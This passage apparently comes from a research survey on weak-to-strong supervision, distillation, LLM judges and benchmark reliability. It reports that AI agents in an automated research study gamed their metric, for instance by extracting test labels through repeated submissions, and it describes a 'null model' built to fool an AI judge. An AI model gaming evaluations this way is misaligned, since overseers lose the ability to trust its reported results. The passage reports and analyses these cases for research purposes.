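The most direct remedy is to remove the teacher's wrong answers before the student trains on them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each teacher answer is right. The network reads the teacher's internal activations at the last token of the answer, which can contain signs of a mistake that the answer itself doesn't show. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right.

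On five multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge, the average scores, in per cent, were:

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Randomly chosen labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 and 7 billion | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo 2, 1 and 13 billion | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 and 8 billion | 52.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
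| Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 billion | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

All these students were well ahead of their teachers before training, so it is more useful to compare their gains with those from training on correct labels. For the 13-billion-parameter student, random labels from the teacher produced 12% of the improvement from correct labels, and trusted labels produced 96%. Trusted and correct labels gave statistically indistinguishable results in five of eight such comparisons, and trusted labels did better in one.

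The filter mattered less for the Qwen3 students, which did well even on randomly chosen labels. A simpler filter, which kept the answers the teacher was most confident about after seeing five worked examples, brought the 8-billion-parameter student to 84.8%, almost the same as with the trust function. In competition mathematics, randomly chosen labels from a teacher that scored only 4.3% raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.0%. Trusted labels raised it to 26.6% and correct ones to 27.4%, so most of the gain didn't come from the filter.

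Training the trust function requires correct labels, though they don't have to come from the task it is used on. For the multiple-choice tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and applied it unchanged to the other tests. It got worse when the form of the task changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. It also can't detect a mistake if the teacher's activations look the same as they do for a correct answer. On the multiple-choice tests, 98% of the labels it kept were correct, but on one set of hard mathematics problems only 69% were.

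### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

A developer with several possible supervisors would normally pick the most accurate. Li and Cai show why this can be the wrong choice. For a linear student that fits its supervisor's labels as closely as its features allow,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

where A is the part of the truth that the student can't represent. The student drops the rest of the supervisor's error, as in the misfit inequality, and comes out ahead if what it drops is larger than A. In one pair of cases, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 both times. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' larger errors are of a kind that it can copy.

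A supervisor with large errors that the student can't copy may therefore be more useful than one with small errors that it can. Similarly, for mixtures of supervisors, Li and Cai prove that the weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be arbitrarily far from the best weights for the student, measured by the student's error beyond A.

Developers can't determine which supervisor to use from unlabelled data alone. Suppose each question has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 at random, and the student can use only u and z. A supervisor always answers 2u + z + v, so its student learns to answer 2u + z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's average squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. Neither model's answers change between the two cases, so a developer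 without any correct answers can't tell which case applies.

A few correct labels can be enough to find the best mixture of supervisors. With five candidate supervisors, this requires determining at most four unknown quantities, however many features the student has. Knowing how the supervisors were trained can reduce that number further. The proofs cover linear students and squared error. They assume that training on a mixture of the supervisors' labels produces the same mixture of the students trained on each supervisor, which doesn't hold when a whole language model is fine-tuned. A developer who fine-tunes the whole model can still train a small trial student on each supervisor's labels and compare the students, instead of the supervisors, on a few questions with known answers.

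## Whether the measured gains are real

A student's higher score can be used to answer Xiao and Zhu's question only if the score measures quality. Attributing the improvement to the supervisor also requires that the supervisor's signal caused the improvement. Either condition can fail, even in a careful experiment.

### When the supervisor's relatives grade the test

Language models also grade finished students on open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a letter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this as a cheaper alternative to human ratings. The strongest available model is a natural choice for both judge and teacher.

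*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when the same model both teaches a student and judges it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the same student model on each set of answers. They then compared the copies in pairs on two popular benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The two models that had taught each pair also judged it.

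The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under the two judges. For example, if each teacher has its own student winning 60% of the comparisons, while the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The measured scores were:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral student, 7 billion | Qwen student, 14 billion |
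|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores show that judges rate their own students higher than other judges do, but not which judge is right. The result for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither is biased, or that they prefer similar answers.

The bias faded as judge and teacher became less closely related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score fell to 8.9% when other models from the same series judged, and to 2.8% with judges from older series. The bias was also weaker in students that learned from the teachers' preferences through DPO, which had a score of only 5.2%. Sharma and colleagues found that copying GPT-4 worked at least as well as learning from its feedback, but GPT-4 also graded those students, so it may have overrated the copies more than the students trained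 on feedback.

Much of the leakage comes from style and formatting. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, removing either one reduced the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming. Judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, and telling them to avoid the bias didn't help.

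A supervisor that compares its own answers with its student's may, however, favour itself, because models tend to rate their own answers higher. A related judge is more likely to inflate the student's measured gain when it compares the student's answers from before and after training, because training has made the later answers more like the judge's own.

### A high score for a constant answer

Judges also tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its win rates for length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a program can get a high win rate even after this adjustment without answering the questions. They submitted a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, and designed the text to confuse the judge, a version of GPT-4.

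The null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, ahead of the best verified models on both. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate before the correction was 76.9%, so the correction added nearly 10 points to a useless answer because it was short.

Ordinary imitation wouldn't lead a student to such a text, and responses that gave only the same self-praise to every prompt won less than 1% of comparisons. But a student trained to raise a judge's score can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it, as in reward overoptimization.

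Developers have since changed both the judges and how they use them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often prefer judges fine-tuned for grading, which can be smaller than general frontier models, more accurate and less prone to common biases. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests the judges, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, uses human experts as graders instead. The one AI judge tested for it showed the familiar biases. However, human grading is expensive, and another group of experts would give somewhat different scores.

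According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes. The paper instead uses the judge's error rates to estimate how many answers are right. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it accepts 62% of a student's answers, then about 60% of them are right. But this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for this student as for the models used to measure them.

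### When the student is better than the judge

A supervisor's answers are a particularly poor test of a student that has become more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. One student gets all of those right plus another 5% of the set, and a second student gets them right plus another 10%. If the students are graded against the supervisor's answers, the first scores 95%, the second scores 90%, and a perfect student would score 80%, because every right answer to a question the supervisor got wrong counts as a mistake.

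*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal happens whenever the models being ranked are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right. Even a judge that grades 90% of each model's answers accurately can put a model's score up to 10 points too high or too low, so in the worst case it could reverse the order of two models almost 20 points apart.

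A sample of true labels can correct the judge's bias. The judge marks a large set of answers, people mark a smaller set of n answers that the judge has also marked, and the estimate is

score = (judge's average mark on the large set) + (average of true mark − judge's mark on the n answers).

The last part estimates the judge's bias for this particular model. A refined version gives the judge less weight if its marks are unreliable. With unlimited marks from the judge, n true labels are then worth as much as

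n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

The reason is that such a judge is wrong in at least half of its rejections. Suppose a student gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge marks 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones correctly. It then rejects 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The squared correlation can be written as the product of two differences:

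ρ² = [ P(wrong | rejected) − P(wrong | accepted) ] · [ P(accepted | right) − P(accepted | wrong) ].

If the judge's marks are positively correlated with the truth, the first difference is at most 1/2 and the second is at most 1. These two bounds give the limit. In the example, ρ² is 0.39, so 100 true labels are worth about 164.

The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the questions are a random sample, and that the judge's marks are correct at least half the time. It compares the judge's accuracy at marking with the student's accuracy at answering, so it fits tasks where marking and answering are about equally hard. If marking is much easier, the saving in true labels can be larger. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the student could make each true label count up to four times.

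On two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, the judges usually reduced the need for true labels by less than the theoretical maximum. With answers marked right or wrong, the judges more than doubled the value of the true labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped, but the savings did not exceed that maximum when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

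This limit applies only to measuring a student. Training with a judge that does only slightly better than chance can still improve the student, but the same judge would be almost useless for proving the improvement.

### Improvement from random rewards

Tests with answer keys avoid the problem of biased judges, but a student can improve on them for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's signal. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual rewards for correct answers with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. The table gives the improvement under each reward:

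| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each response had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

With random rewards, the student reached about 71%. If those rewards had come from a supervisor that scored 60%, the student would have beaten it by about 11 points without learning anything from it. So a student can beat its supervisor even when the supervisor's signal carries no information.

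The second row is the closest to training on a model's labels, since the labels came from the student's own earlier answers. These labels produced a gain of 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards did. The 27.1-point gain alone would suggest that the labels were almost as good as correct ones.

For Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, random and wrong rewards usually brought little or no improvement, and sometimes lowered the score. Shao and colleagues concluded that these rewards brought out something Qwen had learned in pretraining. One candidate was its tendency to write Python code while solving a problem, although it couldn't run the code. Before training with these rewards, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Afterward, over 90% contained code. Without this training, making the model begin each answer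 with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the Qwen model had probably already seen the MATH-500 test. Given only the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of all the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

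The researchers generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps to rule out memorisation, then repeated the training on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. If strong mathematical ability alone explained the earlier gains, random rewards should have helped here too.

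Some of the gain on MATH-500 came from making up for a bad prompt. The untrained model scored much higher without the official chat template, and Wu and colleagues found that training largely brought the score back to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least score higher than the untrained model does when given a few worked examples.

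Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the full text of the problems and solutions. They traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the score on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The gain probably came from better formatting or from skills the model already had.

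Contamination may not explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards also helped stronger models outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though this run later collapsed. A smaller Qwen-Math model that may also have seen the test did not improve as much. But the paper also reports signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher, so this experiment can't rule out contamination.

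Chen and colleagues also dispute Shao and colleagues' argument that clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, favours tokens that are already likely. In Chen and colleagues' runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. Their own theory is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already right most of the time. But even in that theory, random rewards on average favour right answers no more than wrong ones, so it doesn't explain why a model would improve.

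In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The warning also applies to newer models, because Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B. Several of the studies described earlier trained Qwen3 models, and some tested them on AIME 2024, which Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had partly memorised.

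These findings don't invalidate the earlier results. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary distillation from a small model lowered a student's score on AIME 2024, while Direct-OPD raised it. If training of any kind were enough to bring out memorised answers, both methods should have raised the score.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test needs correct answers that don't come from the supervisor or related models. If a program can check the answers, the questions should be newer than the student's training data, like Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Otherwise, people should mark random samples of both models' answers, because an AI judge may favour one of them. The test also needs enough questions. With 500, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance.

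The researchers should also test the student before training, using the best prompt they can find and the same sampling settings as afterwards. They should give the supervisor an equally good prompt. Otherwise, the student might outperform the supervisor only because training taught it the format of the test.

Researchers can test whether the supervisor's signal mattered by training another copy of the student with the supervisor's labels shuffled among the questions, or with random rewards. The questions, settings and amount of training stay the same. Shuffled labels still show the student what an answer should look like, but they contain no information about any particular question. If the supervisor writes full answers, shuffling them would teach the student to ignore the question. The supervisor's wrong answers are a better control in that case because they keep its style and format,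 although they may include some sound reasoning. Repeating the test with several random seeds and more than one model family guards against a lucky run or a peculiarity of Qwen.

A control with shuffled labels could change what Goel and colleagues' results mean. Their students rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. If students trained on shuffled labels had stayed at 75.1%, the supervisors' labels would account for the whole gain. If they had reached 80%, they would have beaten their supervisors without any real supervision, and the actual labels would account for only 2.5 points. A fair test also needs the strong ceiling, which shows how much the students could have gained.

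## Whether the gains hold in production models and unfamiliar tasks

Most of the experiments so far used small open models and tested the student on the kind of question it had trained on. Developers also need to know whether the methods work on the much larger models they sell, and on requests that the training data didn't cover. A study Anthropic published in April 2026 addresses both questions. AI agents found ways to make one weakly supervised student almost as good as one trained on correct labels, but when the researchers tried one of these methods on a production model, it made no measurable difference.

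### A search by nine AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer pretrained model with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The supervisor learned from correct labels on one part of the data, then labelled another part for the larger model. The test combined new questions from the same datasets with questions from two other benchmarks.

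Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, such as training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, or teaching the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace and a different broad starting direction, and they shared their findings and code.

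A PGR of 0.23 already means that the student beat its supervisor, so the agents widened an existing lead. The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and built on whatever scored well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

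### How one of the methods worked

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It begins with a probe, a small classifier that reads the student's internal activations. Training the probe requires no labels. It uses each pair of answers in both orders to search for a direction in the activations that gives consistent verdicts. Consistency doesn't determine which end of that direction means "better", so the program picks the end that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels.

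Next, the program picks training examples, favouring those where the probe and the supervisor agree, and fine-tunes the student on the supervisor's labels for one pass. It then makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves the student towards the changes that raise this quantity, averaged over 200 unlabelled pairs:

( 1 − | p − (1 − q) | ) · | 2p − 1 |.

Here p is the student's probability that answer A is better when A comes first, and q is its probability that B is better when B comes first. The first factor rewards giving the same verdict in both orders, and the second rewards confidence. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favours whichever answer comes first, with p and q both at 0.9, scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

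The supervisor's labels don't appear in this formula, and a student that consistently preferred the worse answer would score just as well. The labels therefore matter mainly at the start, when they steer the student toward preferring the better answer. That fits the view that weak labels identify a task the student can already do. The method also combines the predictions of 16 training runs, which averages out some random errors. This would presumably also help a student trained on correct labels, so part of the 0.93 may have little to do with weak supervision.

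### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, in which the student judged whether a mathematical solution or piece of code was correct. They could adjust settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned methods achieved about half that. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's own judgements before training, and these were much poorer for code.

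The agents had also found ways to score well on these two tasks without any supervision. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, they wrote tests and ran the programs, or worked out which model had written each solution and how often that model was right. Some extracted the test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Tests on unfamiliar data didn't reveal the shortcuts, because patterns such as the most common answer being right also held in the harder questions the researchers had set aside.

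For the production trial, Wen and colleagues chose a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the study identifies the method as this one. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each pair of answers and weighs its label against the student's own prediction. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the supervisor labels B as better. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the odds fall to 4 × 0.4/0.6, which gives A a probability of 0.73. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.31. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the program then repeats the estimate using the trained student's predictions.

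On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences, the method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, since the model had to reply with a single token, "A" or "B", without reasoning first. The result shows that a high PGR on two small models doesn't reliably predict how the same method will perform elsewhere, though one trial of one method can't show that weak supervision fails at this scale.

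### Preferences from another dataset

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested unfamiliar data more systematically. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion each supervised an 8-billion-parameter model from its own family. The study trained each reward model on one of six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. It then tested each student on the other two datasets in the same category, which had different prompts, answer styles and labelling rules.

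This gives 24 transfers for each training method. Students that simply copied the supervisor's labels beat their supervisors in 22 of them, tied in one and were 0.04 points behind in the last. Their average lead was about 2.4 points on the new data, compared with 1.2 points on the datasets they had trained on.

The paper's title is more pessimistic because the paper also compares the students with models trained on correct labels. On familiar data, the students scored 1.01 points below those models. On unfamiliar data, they scored 6.37 points below a model trained on correct labels for the new dataset. Weak supervision accounts for only 1.15 of those 6.37 points. A student trained on correct labels for the original dataset would still have been about 5.2 points behind, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset.

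PGR is nearly useless when the supervisor scores almost as high as the ceiling. On one harmlessness dataset, the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor, so a Qwen student that beat the supervisor by 0.82 points had a PGR of about 10.

ANCHOR, the paper's method, penalises the student when its internal representations drift from their pretrained state. It raised the student's average lead over its supervisor on unfamiliar data to about 3.4 points, which suggests that ordinary training on weak labels erodes some of what the student learned in pretraining. It doesn't always work. A Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its supervisor by 8.2 points on another helpfulness dataset, but a Qwen student trained and tested on the same data ended 2.6 points below its supervisor. All these figures measure how well reward models pick the preferred answer, and a chatbot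 trained with those reward models could behave differently.

### Phi-4 and Nemotron-4

Developers of released models have reported students that passed their teachers, but with much less control over the causes. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters that learned largely from text written by other models. They name GPT-4o as its teacher. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two of 13 tests, graduate-level science (GPQA) and competition mathematics (MATH), and scored lower on the rest. These are six of the results, in per cent:

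| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4's lead in mathematics is unlikely to come from memorised questions, because it also outscored much larger models on the American AMC competitions of November 2024, which took place after Microsoft had collected the training data. The limited-feedback argument predicts a wide gap on rare facts, like the one on SimpleQA, but a small model also has less room to store such facts.

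Abdin and colleagues conclude that their methods "go beyond distillation", and their account of the training supports this. The model-written part of Phi-4's roughly 10 trillion training tokens started from human-written web pages, books and code. Microsoft also collected tens of millions of human-written problems and solutions, and found human questions much more useful than synthetic ones. Where solutions were unreliable, it replaced them with model-written answers and used majority voting to make these more accurate. It checked synthetic code by running it. Phi-4 outscored its teacher on two tests with help from human text, voting and code checks, so we can't tell from its scores what imitation alone would have achieved.

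NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes something closer to a weak-to-strong experiment. NVIDIA used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from another company, to write conversations and candidate answers, then trained an unfinished version of its own 340-billion-parameter model on them. The student outperformed Mixtral, and NVIDIA concluded that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model." It then used the student to write better data for a later version.

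NVIDIA attributes the first student's success to its base model, which was already better than the one behind Mixtral. Pretraining also gave the student its advantage in Burns and colleagues' experiments. But NVIDIA didn't rely on Mixtral's answers alone. It used a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples to discard poor conversations and rank answers. Where correct answers or checking programs existed, it used those instead, and it added several existing datasets, some with human labels. Both the base model and the data improved in the second round, so their effects can't be separated there either.

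### Merging specialist teachers

In 2026 many developers adopted a method in which the teachers are specialised versions of the student. The developer fine-tunes one general model, makes several copies and trains each by reinforcement learning in one subject. The original model then learns by on-policy distillation, with the specialist in each prompt's subject as its teacher. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers.

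Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares a merged student with 309 billion parameters to its best teacher on 12 benchmarks. Separate specialists were the best teachers on seven:

| Benchmark | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
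| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student passed its teacher on five of the seven benchmarks, mostly by tiny margins. On the other five benchmarks, no teacher was better than the student's earlier version, so the changes there show how much scores move for reasons other than learning from a better teacher. Three of those five have answer keys, and scores on them changed by between −0.6 and +0.9 points. Only the student's 1.8-point lead on HMMT clearly exceeds that range. By default, Xiaomi also adds rewards for correct outcomes to the teachers' grades, and those rewards can raise a student's score above its teacher's even without imitation.

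Smaller experiments give clearer results, usually reported as the share of the specialists' gain that the student keeps, where 0% is the student's score before merging and 100% is the specialists' score. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and three specialists. The student kept 94% of the gain and scored below the specialists on four of five benchmarks. When the researchers trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the merged student and merged again, the student kept 99%.

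Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a stronger and much larger teacher from outside the family. The student's score on AIME 2026 dropped from 65.3% to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had before merging. At the start of training, the KL divergence between student and teacher was almost five times as large as with the original specialist, and most of the larger model's feedback penalised what the student wrote.

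*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much poorer result with SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Standard merging kept only 36% of the specialists' gain. The main cause was an imbalance in the training. Prompts about following instructions made up 20% of the total, but their answers were so short that they supplied only 1% of the tokens the student learned from. After the researchers corrected this and two related problems, the student kept 83% of the gain.

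Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, started from the same student and specialists and kept 94% even with the standard method, though they used different training data and slightly different tests. The earlier shortfall therefore came from the training setup. Their own method needs no subject labels. At each token, it gives more weight to the teachers whose predictions changed most through specialist training. The resulting students averaged 30.0 and 30.4, depending on the training prompts, compared with 30.5 for the specialists.

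The largest comparison comes from Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They merged specialists into four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of subjects and four kinds of distillation. The students kept 93% to 99% of the gain in all 32 cases. Plain fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers did as well as on-policy distillation, which took 15 to 23 times as much computing time to train the 8-billion-parameter model.

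These results look very much like the limit on imitation. When teachers and student are the same size and start from the same model, the student ends up at its teachers' level or slightly below. For the student to surpass them, developers have had to add something to imitation, such as Xiaomi's outcome rewards or ExOPD's exaggeration of what the specialists learned.

But the merged student beats each of its teachers on average across subjects. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the best specialist averaged 27.8 across mathematics, programming and instruction following, about two points less than the merged students, because it was weak outside its own subject. The developer already knew which teacher to use for each prompt, or could estimate it from the teachers' own changes, so the student gained breadth without surpassing any specialist in its own subject.

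A student can also match a stronger teacher on the tasks it trains on while becoming much worse at unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 8-billion-parameter specialists, then tested it on tasks outside the specialists' subjects. With three specialists in tasks such as online shopping and database queries, plain fine-tuning kept 99% of the gain, but the student's score on unfamiliar tasks fell by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation kept only 73% of the gain, and the score fell by 3.3 points. When the specialists were the same size as the student, the score fell by 5.4 points with fine-tuning and 2.1 points with on-policy distillation.

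### Distillation between companies

Companies may not document the largest uses of imitation. OpenAI, for example, has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. Distillation is a standard technique, and DeepSeek openly used it to make smaller models from R1, but a company has little reason to disclose that it distilled a competitor's model.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. That gap has too many possible causes to show that imitation limits a model's performance. Chinese developers may have less computing power or may have started later. The comparison also uses the wrong teacher. A student that learned from an American model released in the spring could have overtaken that model by December and still be behind its successors. Testing whether it did would require knowing which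 model supplied the answers and comparing the student with that version.

A Chinese model that took the lead would not prove that imitators can outperform their teachers either, because Chinese developers also pretrain their own models and use reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also learned from specialist teachers. Nobody outside the companies can say what distillation contributed without knowing how much of the training data came from American models and how the same model would have performed without that data.

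### From weak models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of a human supervisor to study whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They warn of two ways this substitution may make the problem look easier than it is.

The first concerns the student's pretraining data. GPT-4 was pretrained on a great deal of text by people who were far better at the test tasks than the small models supervising it. That text probably included questions much like the science questions in the experiments, along with good answers. A few weak labels could then be enough to bring out an ability that people had already demonstrated. A future model couldn't learn superhuman abilities from human demonstrations. It might learn them by trial and error, for example, and they could be harder to bring out with labels. The image networks that beat AlexNet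 offer some reassurance, because they were pretrained on pictures without labels.

Human mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a smaller model's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, which is encouraging. But nobody had pretrained those students to predict what a small language model would get wrong. Pretraining on human text does teach a model to predict what people write, including their misconceptions. If a person labels the answers, a capable student might most easily learn to predict what that person would say, including the errors.

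The planted-mistake experiments in *ErrOPD* add to this worry. Students quickly picked up mistakes they already made occasionally, and a model pretrained on human text will already make many human mistakes. Experiments with weak model supervisors can't reproduce this situation, so even a PGR close to 1 in them wouldn't show how a student would respond to human supervisors.
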